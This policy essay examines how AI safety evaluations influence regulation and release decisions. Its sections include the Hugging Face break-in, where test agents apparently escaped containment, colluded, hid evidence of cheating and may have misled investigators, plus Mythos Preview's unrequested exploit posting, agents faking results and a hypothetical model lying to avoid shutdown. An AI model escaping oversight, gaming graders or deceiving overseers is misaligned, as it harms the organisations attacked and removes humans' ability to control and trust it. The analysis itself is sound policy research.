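In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. Jackson (2025) reports in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that a central aim of the bill was to make government testing before release compulsory. Nine companies had so far agreed to such testing voluntarily. By February 2025 anonymous Labour sources were telling the Guardian that ministers had delayed the bill to please the Trump administration. In December, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that Parliament had still not received a bill.

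The clearest sign of tactical use in the British case comes from a February 2026 hearing, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which regulators could block a dangerous AI system before it was deployed. His main example was a set of legal conditions on automated decision-making. She then suggested that Britain had no prior approval system for AI like the one for medicines. Narayan replied that UK AISI assesses models before release and that regulators enforce existing law afterwards.

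The minister was asked who could act on the tests, but because UK AISI has no power to stop a release, his answer showed only that tests existed. He may well have believed the combination was adequate, and he described it only as a starting position.

Pressure for a law grew during the year. In September the same committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI systems, which tests of frontier models do little to resolve. Its chair, Alex Sobel, warned that the government would notice the growing risks too late if it took a wait-and-see approach to such a fast-moving industry, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported that more than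 20 countries had backed a Finnish-led call for mandatory testing before release, but that Britain had not signed it.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs parts of a letter from UK AISI. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes the G20 countries will agree at their summit in November 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. When MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. The government has no timetable for a bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

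Burnham treated an uncertain warning from his own testers as urgent instead of asking for more evidence, which is close to what Casper and colleagues want from governments. But he then delayed legislation to pursue an international agreement. There is a case for this, since most frontier developers are foreign and a common standard would bind more of them than a British one. But the agreement may never come. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his position with Trump's, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails. A G20 compact without the United States would leave out the country where most leading developers are based.

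The UK government is spending more on tests without making them compulsory. The Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). UK AISI helps companies with independent evaluation if they want it. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported in September that officials had threatened developers with legislation if they were not open about new models. Such a threat could make companies more open without a bill, but only while they believe a bill might follow.

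### Getting used to alarming results

Postponement may also make later tests less useful. Leicht warned of this when OpenAI's o1 model was new. At the time, no country required a model to pass particular tests before release, and evaluators rarely recommended for or against releasing a model. They published a worrying result, the company released the model anyway, and nothing terrible happened. Leicht feared that each time this happened again, people would learn that such results need no response.

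If a later result is serious, opponents of regulation can point out that evaluators also worried about o1, which did no great damage. Leicht thinks this comparison would be false but hard to rebut in a political debate. The earlier result may have been a sign of where the technology was heading, not a claim that o1 itself was dangerous.

He puts part of the responsibility on evaluators. If they believe a model is seriously dangerous now, they should openly oppose its release. If they are worried about later models, they should not let their findings sound like an emergency. He proposes that somebody, not necessarily the testers, attach a plain recommendation to each set of results, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. The recommendation would also state whether the concern was about this model or its successors. People could later check whether a warning had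 been wrong.

Leicht argues from incentives and offers no measurements, and later events provide evidence both for and against the argument. OpenAI's responses to the hacking result on Astra and the behaviour tests of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that two years of alarming system cards had not made the company indifferent. But it released Astra despite the bad result on monitoring, and the hacking result came a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. People may stay alert to the kinds of danger they have already seen but get used to test results about other kinds.

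### When it is right to wait

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written by 96 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for stronger evidence may leave society exposed, especially if AI abilities improve suddenly. The dilemma gives no general reason to prefer either course. A simple calculation can show what properties a test would need to justify waiting for its results.

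Suppose releasing a model gains 100 if it is safe and loses 900 if it is dangerous, and 5% of such models are dangerous. Out of 2,000 models, 1,900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. Releasing them all gains 190,000 and loses 90,000, for a net gain of 100,000, or 50 per model. Releasing none gains nothing, so a company with no test should release.

Now add a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

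| | Dangerous | Safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test flags the model | 80 | 190 |
| Test passes the model | 20 | 1,710 |

If the company releases only the models that pass, it gains 171,000 from the safe ones and loses 18,000 from the 20 dangerous ones that the test missed. That leaves 153,000, or 76.5 per model, which is 26.5 more than without the test. Waiting for the test is therefore worthwhile if the delay loses the company less than 26.5 per model. Even a perfect test would raise the average only to 95, so it could justify a delay that loses at most 45 per model.

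The whole benefit comes from holding back the flagged models. Releasing those 270 would gain 19,000 and lose 72,000. A much weaker test that caught only 15% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, would flag 15 dangerous models and 190 safe ones. Releasing them would gain 19,000 and lose 13,500. The company should therefore release every model, flagged or not, so the average stays at 50 and the test adds no value. At this rate of false alarms, a test has to catch more than about 21% of dangerous models to change a sensible decision.

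A good test is worth just as little to a company that will ignore the result. The company still puts all 2,000 models on sale, the average is again 50, and any time spent on testing is wasted.

Whether a test is worth waiting for also depends on what share of models are dangerous, which people disagree about. If only 1% are dangerous, the better test flags 16 dangerous models and 198 safe ones. Releasing all the flagged models gains 19,800 and loses 14,400, so they would be released anyway and even this test doesn't change the decision. Two people who put the share at 1% and 5% can therefore disagree about whether to wait for the same test without either of them stalling.

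The test's value also depends on who bears the harm. Suppose the company would bear only 100 of the 900, and the public the rest. The company would then gain 19,000 and lose 8,000 by releasing the 270 flagged models, so it would want to release them. The test would not help the company decide, even though it is worth 26.5 per model to society as a whole. The company might still run the test to reassure regulators, which would be tactical use.

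All these figures assume that the model stays off the market during the test, but governments that wait for evidence before making a rule usually can't assume that. If companies release every model while officials study the matter, the expected harm is 5% of 900, or 45 per model, for as long as the study lasts. Waiting then makes sense only if the models now on sale are probably safe enough, or if the government could still act in time once it had the evidence.

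### How to tell waiting from stalling

A stated deadline is the simplest sign that waiting is prudent, because people can then see when a decision is overdue. The deadline can be approximate. For example, Newsom said he would work with the legislature during its next session, which gave his critics a commitment to hold him to.

A stated result that would trigger action is even more informative. The test can affect officials' decision if they can name a finding that would lead them to regulate. Otherwise, the calculation above suggests that the test has no value to them as evidence, and they probably want it for some other reason. There are legitimate exceptions, since nobody can list in advance every way a new technology might go wrong. But an official who can't specify a score could still promise to decide, for or against, when the study is finished.

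People's actions while they wait for test results also help show whether they want the evidence or want to delay the decision. Those who want the evidence usually try to get the power to obtain it, for example by requiring developers to hand over results or let testers in. They may also limit a release to selected users until the results arrive. If someone responds to the results by asking for a different study, it starts to look as if they wanted the delay.

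Britain will soon be another test of this view. UK AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The proposals could specify which findings should lead governments to step in. Burnham has warned that waiting for the November 2027 summit would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But his government has set a date only for the compact. If the G20 countries fail to agree, nothing Britain has announced would oblige ministers to introduce the bill.

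## The view that results mainly change how people think

Test results can influence policy by changing what people regard as the problem, which Weiss called enlightenment. On this view, few results settle a release or a law, but together they change which dangers officials take seriously and which responses they will consider. For example, when Andy Burnham read MPs part of a letter from UK AISI in November 2026, the letter could have changed what they regard as the problem, even though nobody in the chamber was about to approve or block a model.

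### Knowledge creep

In her 1980 article, Weiss called the process "knowledge creep". She avoided the usual term "utilization" in the title because research only occasionally supplies an answer that officials use. More often, ideas from many studies gradually change how they see an issue. Weiss later suggested that decision-makers might take five or ten years to respond to consistent evidence.

Suppose an official reads in 2024 that a model can solve beginners' hacking exercises, and in 2025 that a newer one can solve harder ones. The official acts on neither result. In 2026 a colleague proposes testing models before release, and the official finds this sensible, though it would have sounded alarmist two years earlier. The results changed what the official considers reasonable, but no memo connects them to the decision.

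Much of what happens in a release decision depends on choices people made before testing the model. Astra's hacking results could slow OpenAI down only because the company had already put hacking on its short list of severe dangers. Lessons also carry over from one model to the next. The sycophantic GPT-4o update led OpenAI to change its rules for later launches, an effect we would miss if we asked only whether the evidence had stopped that update. However, that lesson came from a launch that went wrong, not from a test.

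When findings spread through knowledge creep, nobody has to check them. A company that applies a threshold must at least ask whether its test was valid, but people rarely ask this about something they think everyone knows. This is why Weiss warned that wrong ideas can spread the same way as right ones.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known finding to spread like this is a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It plots each model's time horizon against its release date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a given reliability. METR usually reports the horizon at 50% reliability.

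METR finds a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and having the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model has not necessarily worked for that long itself.

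In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the time horizon of leading models such as o3 at around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

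The choice of tasks affects these figures. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

People have used the chart to argue about much more than software. A Google DeepMind engineer wrote in 2025 that many people first encountered the idea that AI would be a big deal through the chart. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report and draws lessons from it for AI policy. In April 2026 Rishi Bommasani, who had led the 2024 call for evidence-based policy, described METR's measurements as "hugely influential" well beyond Silicon Valley.

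The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart and AI companies competing for the highest score. METR wanted to help the public and policymakers understand the pace of progress, but the chart can also persuade investors to pay for more data centres. Informing people can therefore speed up the development that worries the researchers.

This evidence shows that the chart is famous and that people who advise governments use it, but not that any official changed position because of it. The same article notes that some readers read the chart as confirming what they already believed.

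Critics think the chart is a case of what Weiss feared. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued in January 2026 that METR used unrealistic tasks and timed a group of people that was too small and unrepresentative. He took the chart's popularity as a sign of "how easily flawed research can win even expert assent". In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained in May 2025 that METR's technical report was careful about its limits but its blog and tweets left the qualifications out. METR's *Notes* include a January 2026 reply to common misreadings, though it probably reached fewer people than the chart did.

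By late 2026, the chart could be compared with AI companies' own data. Naam pointed out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this data gave much shorter horizons for everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with METR's estimate of 27 hours.

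Both measurements can be right because they cover different kinds of work. METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that a program can check, while a research job inside a company is often messier. OpenAI's agents were also improving quickly, having completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. But a policymaker who remembers only that "AI can do 27-hour tasks" will overestimate what AI can do in an ordinary office today.

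Another METR study offers better evidence that evaluators can change minds. In November 2026 it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought this was further off. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI speeding up the development of its own successors.)

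Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz already believed that AI was accelerating, and changed his views only slightly. All of these people follow AI closely, however, so officials may respond differently.

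### Claude Mythos Preview and the White House

The hacking results of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may have influenced the US government within weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Between April and June the White House moved towards testing frontier models before release. This was a considerable change of emphasis for an administration that had encouraged open-weight releases a year earlier.

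The sequence fits the enlightenment view because the White House began to consider an option it had shown little interest in. The government's request that Anthropic restrict two of its models also suggests that the officials' worry was hacking.

But we can't tell from the timing alone what persuaded officials. They learned of the results while Anthropic was turning away customers, and the lost sales may have impressed them more than any score. Two months is also far quicker than the years Weiss had in mind. Earlier findings may have prepared officials to believe this one, or it may have been startling enough on its own, and the timing fits both explanations.

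The White House was also changing its approach while outsiders were still checking the evidence. A June review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. The alarm was therefore at least partly justified.

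### Do incidents change minds more than tests?

A rival explanation is that people mostly ignore test results until something goes wrong. The strongest evidence for this is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, although the break-in began during a test.

OpenAI ran a hacking evaluation on agents built from its most powerful models and accidentally included about 200 impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They escaped the environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, where they carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. They also broke into some of OpenAI's research computers.

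OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack as part of an effort to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents wrongly believed that the grading system would fail them for cheating, and they hid evidence of what they had done. Some persuaded others to sacrifice themselves to get information for the group.

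The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company limited them to one week of an episode that lasted two months. The agents' records were so long that the investigators had to use AI to read them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They didn't notice it lying to them but weren't confident they would have caught it if it had.

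OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. Not For Private Gain describes how one OpenAI team noticed agents communicating in May but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June the staff handling the problem linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and restarted the hacking evaluations three days later. OpenAI learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

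METR had given the industry a broader warning in May. Its *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers had acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Yet one of the investigators titled an essay on the July break-in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Ajeya Cotra, an investigator, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

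OpenAI said afterwards that it would restrict internet access, isolate its test environments better and spend more on monitoring the models' reasoning, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. It also planned to escalate security alerts faster and to pause work if staff could not quickly explain an alert. METR called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

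Representative Suhas Subramanyam said companies should have to report incidents and containment failures. He was already a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act and had asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, which The Indian Express describes as a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

OpenAI also put more people to work on the problem. The time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and OpenAI says this growth accelerated significantly after its response to the incident. But the Astra hacking tests, which followed within weeks, may account for part of the increase.

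This is good evidence that an incident can move a company to act after it has ignored weaker signals, but it doesn't show that tests have no influence of their own. The White House turned towards pre-release testing before the break-in, and experts changed their minds about Anthropic's research speed even though nothing had gone wrong there.

The ideas people turned to after the break-in weren't new either. For example, both sides of the 2024 dispute over evidence-based policy had already wanted incident reporting. An incident may determine when officials act, while earlier research determines which remedies they have heard of. If so, the two explanations are partly compatible, and findings that spread before an incident matter more than they seem to at the time.

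### What evidence reaches American regulators

Ideas can spread through news, private briefings and conversation, which are hard to study. Public comments are easier to study. A US agency usually has to invite comments on a proposed regulation and consider them before issuing the final version. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence in comments on 40 federal dockets (proposed regulations or requests for information) about AI.

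They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, duplicates and unusable files. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against hand-labeled comments. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

Businesses cited less than any other type of organization. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment of that length would have nearly ten. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as much as businesses, and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

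These results weigh against some critics' worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. Companies can still influence officials through lobbying, testimony and the media. Tran and colleagues also note that low citation rates are hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and they describe those calls as a potential delay tactic. But a company might cite little because it is relying on its own experience, so the citation counts can't establish a motive.

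About 42% of the research citations were to preprints that had not been peer reviewed when the commenter cited them. All types of commenter cited preprints at similar rates. AI research moves quickly and a preprint may be sound, but regulators are hearing about much of this research before other scientists have formally checked it. Commenters also often cited themselves. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 accounted for 55% of self-citations, and they included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses.

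The study covers all kinds of evidence about AI, so it can't show how often commenters cite safety evaluations. A system card on a company's site would probably count as a website, and Tran and colleagues did not examine what the websites contained. They also did not study how commenters used each source or whether the sources affected the regulators.

Other research they cite gives reason for caution about that effect. Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules and found that the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to make their decisions easier to defend in court. An official may still learn from a comment that changes no rule, but a citation alone is poor evidence that this happened.

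### The rabbit-duck problem

Both sides of a dispute can also see the same findings and still not move closer to agreement. Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. Many evaluation results have the form "the model does x under conditions y". People who already worried about x take the result as proof that the danger is real, while people who didn't worry point to y and say that the testers prompted the behavior.

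Suppose testers tell a model to pursue a goal at any cost, and it then lies to them to avoid shutdown. A supporter of regulation can say that the model is capable of scheming against people, while an opponent can say that it followed its instructions.

Leicht thinks both readings can be too simple. A model may be able to scheme just because it has become generally more capable, and whether it tends to scheme matters more. But users also give models reckless instructions, and nobody should want a widely used model that could scheme after one bad prompt. The disagreement makes it hard to write a threshold, since one side will say the model has crossed it whenever testers get it to scheme, and the other will dismiss the test as a toy example.

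Leicht recommends more tests of what models do when they aren't prompted to misbehave, which make the second reading less plausible. For misuse, he wants testers to explain how much harm the model's help would add.

The agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, without being told to attack it, yet people emphasized different parts of the story. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told reporters that the impossible tasks had essentially triggered the break-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, stressed that the company could run thousands of agents with no oversight or licence. The two points are compatible, but Bernstein's leads towards better test design and Kokotajlo's towards regulation.

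Opposing sides may not read the same findings. According to a 2025 study that Tran and colleagues cite, congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties mostly cite different research. Only 5% of the papers they cited were cited by both sides. If the two sides also draw on different AI research, each could become better informed while their views move further apart.

### Designing evaluations for policymakers

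Evaluators can try to make their results harder to misread. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on the research institute RAND's approach, Kevin Wei advises them to first ask whether a result would get policymakers' attention and whether policymakers could act on it. The result should connect to something policymakers already care about and to a tool they have, such as export controls.

Evaluators then have to choose a method. More realistic tests require more money, time and expertise. Multiple-choice questions require the least, followed by open-ended questions, long multi-step tasks, and finally uplift studies. Wei advises keeping the test as simple and realistic as possible.

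Finally, a policymaker may have only a minute to read the result. Wei recommends a short summary that relates the score to a specific risk, a threshold and possible responses. The threshold also helps when risk rises gradually. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, officials may otherwise never see a reason to act, even though the total increase is large.

This is sensible advice for getting noticed, and a clear account of the risk should make people less likely to interpret the same result differently. But Wei accepts that evaluators may end up testing abilities that are not the most worrying in isolation. If many evaluators choose what to test this way, officials will hear most about dangers that fit their existing concerns and powers, and may pay too little attention to new kinds of danger.

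### Why the view is hard to disprove

The enlightenment view explains little about how governments respond to alarming results, because it fits any response. If a government acts, a supporter of the view can say that the result changed minds, and if it does nothing, that the idea is still spreading. Either explanation may be correct in a particular case.

To test this view, researchers would need to know what officials thought before a result came out. They could interview the same officials every few months, asking them to rank the dangers of AI and say which policies they would consider. If a result about hacking changes how officials think, those who heard about it should move hacking up their lists more than those who didn't, and the change should last. Asking officials afterwards what influenced them would give much weaker evidence, because they may have forgotten or may prefer to credit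 research.

Researchers could also compare drafts of a bill from before and after an evaluation result, looking for new definitions or requirements that match it. Minutes and briefing papers could show whether the drafters had seen the result or were reacting to an incident in the news. When a result and an incident come close together, as they did in the summer of 2026, dates alone won't show which one led to the change.

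An experiment would provide better evidence. Evaluators could brief a randomly chosen half of the interested congressional offices on a new finding, then question all of them several months later. News coverage and conversations between offices would reduce any difference between the two groups, so seeing no difference would not prove that the finding had no influence. But if many such briefings had no visible effect on what staff feared or proposed, it would be hard to maintain that evaluations work mainly by changing how officials think.

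## Whether written thresholds or judgement settle the outcome

Anyone can compare a release with what the company's framework required at the time, while gradual changes in thinking are hard to trace. People who think evaluation results decide releases rely on the frameworks' written rules. Those who think results only justify releases reply that the frameworks leave the important choices to executives and that companies rewrite the rules when they become inconvenient.

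If written rules settle the outcome, an outsider who knows only the framework and the test results should be able to predict the decision. This would have worked fairly well for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that the model had a dangerous biological ability and applied the protections its policy required, but not for Claude Mythos Preview a year later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

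Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be far more capable than its predecessors. The company normally let staff use a new model once it did well enough on tests during training. This time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it first held a 24-hour review. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could use it in tools that let it act on the company's systems.

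The reviewers ran about a dozen quick assessments, such as replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and pressing the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders agreed, and staff began using the model on 24 February 2026.

The review missed the worst behaviour. Later, a tester told an early version to escape from a sealed computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, but it also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another early version was asked to stop one evaluation and shut down everyone else's similar evaluations too. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first let staff use the model.

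Anthropic blamed the review's design. The automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of everyday use. The one-day limit also encouraged testers to look for obvious failures. The review's result could have kept the model from staff, but the review was a weak test of the danger that worried Anthropic most.

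The hacking results were much clearer. With little human help, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. In one test, Anthropic gave models a set of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack, with some of the browser's protections removed. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with fewer than 1% for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The model failed a similar exercise on industrial systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

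Anthropic said it based its release decision on these findings. It offered the model only to selected organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. But according to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and the automation of research, but not hacking. It judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low, so an outsider applying the policy would have predicted a general launch.

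One reading is that test results changed a decision without any rule. Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model, and the restrictions fit the results because the partners were defenders who could use the model to repair software. Anthropic also said it planned to block dangerous hacking requests in models it released generally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that a successor with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, became publicly available in June. This suggests that Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards.

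Critics can answer that the policy was supposed to govern catastrophic risk but had no threshold for the model's most alarming ability. Executives could have released the model generally without breaking the policy, and under more commercial pressure they might have. Because Anthropic had not said in advance which hacking results would make a model too dangerous for general release, we don't know how much weaker this one would have had to be.

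Both readings can be right. Anthropic probably did act on the results, but its policy gave no assurance that it would.

### Did Anthropic publish its risk discussion on time?

The same release led to an argument about a deadline. The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the changed risks when it "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model. The policy also required one within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, 42 days after staff began using Mythos Preview.

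Critics argued that this was probably too late, because some partners had received the model weeks earlier. The system card treats the limited release in April as one that required a discussion, so it is hard to see why the earlier, even more limited release did not require one. Anthropic's defenders replied that "publicly" most naturally means that members of the public can use the model, and at that point they could not. On this reading, the requirement never applied, and the wording in the system card may be left over from an earlier draft.

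The critics were less sure about the 30-day rule. Anthropic had called the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models". The policy did not specify whether such an increase was "significant", or how soon the company had to decide after giving staff the model.

The delay probably did little harm. But people who read the 30-day deadline closely disagreed about whether the 30 days had started, even though such a deadline seems to leave no room for judgement.

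### Anthropic's move to overall risk assessment

Until February 2026, Anthropic had to decide for each model whether it needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level". Its tests were meant to show whether a model was above or below a threshold. Version 3 of the company's safety policy kept thresholds but put more weight on an overall assessment of risk, which Anthropic publishes in its risk reports. When a new model is significantly more capable, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the model changes the latest report. If Anthropic believes its protections are already good enough, it may say less about whether the model has crossed a threshold.

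Anthropic wrote the new version partly because the biology tests were inconclusive and partly because it doubted whether it should pause alone while less careful rivals went ahead. This doubt led it to drop its promise to pause even if rivals did not. In an update to their 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length.

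Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview is an early example of the new approach. One threshold covers models that "significantly help" expert teams make biological or chemical weapons far worse than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make such teams more productive in general. The company said it had meant a much larger change, like giving the team constant access to a world-leading expert. In a trial, biologists with PhDs used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical flaws. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold and said it would probably revise the wording.

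This is a sensible reading of a badly worded rule. It is also a company deciding what its rule meant after seeing the results.

Another threshold is crossed if AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that two years of progress takes one. Anthropic tracks its models' scores across many benchmarks, and the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the change in trend. Most of that range is above two, but the company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the researchers responsible for the gains said they had made them without much help from AI.

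Anthropic also surveyed technical staff, who estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. It argued that this would less than double overall progress, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. That conclusion depends on how productivity translates into progress. If progress is proportional to productivity raised to some power, then four times the productivity gives 1.7 times the progress at a power of 0.4, twice the progress at 0.5, which reaches the threshold, and 2.3 times at 0.6. Anthropic said productivity would have to rise roughly ten times further to double progress, which implies a power of about 0.19.

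The policy does not specify this number and estimates of it vary, so the numerical threshold still left the answer to Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been in the same conclusion about any earlier model. It also acknowledged that its most direct evidence, the interviews with researchers, was the hardest to substantiate publicly, though it gave some outside reviewers more detail.

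### OpenAI's rival-release clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework is flexible in a different way, with a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements after a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker protections. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collects reactions to the new rules.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus took the clause as a sign that competition, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to another change, which removed a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of models, but he was glad that OpenAI had updated a document it was not strictly required to have.

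The usual argument for such clauses is that a fixed standard puts careful companies at a disadvantage. If one company keeps expensive safeguards while its rivals drop theirs, customers may move to the rivals and the public may be no safer. OpenAI still had this concern in November 2026, when its leaders proposed safety standards for all developers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company argued that shared standards would protect more cautious developers from this disadvantage. The company said it had paused its own training that autumn without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

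The clause makes decisions harder to predict from test results, because the same score can require different safeguards depending on what a rival has done. Such clauses also become more dangerous as more companies adopt them. Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions at Google DeepMind and in Anthropic's earlier policy, and warn that one company lowering its standards lowers the baseline for the rest. OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the rival, but that only keeps it from having the weakest safeguards. Its promise not to meaningfully increase overall risk is stricter, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept that promise.

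### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to accompany the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework applies parts of that approach to legal duties in California and the European Union.

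The upper two of the three risk tiers in OpenAI's governance framework closely match the older High and Critical thresholds for hacking and biology. The framework does not repeat the earlier clause on rival releases. It requires OpenAI to publish any material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. OpenAI must also write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification.

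The governance framework also has tiers for loss of control, one of which describes a model that can reliably evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the kind of ability that worried testers in Astra. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and does not attach particular safeguards to them. It decides whether a model has reached any tier through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it sets no numerical limit on the risk it will accept. Outsiders can therefore read more about a decision under the newer framework, but they can't predict it much more easily.

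### Reviews and safety cases

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and considered the original, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

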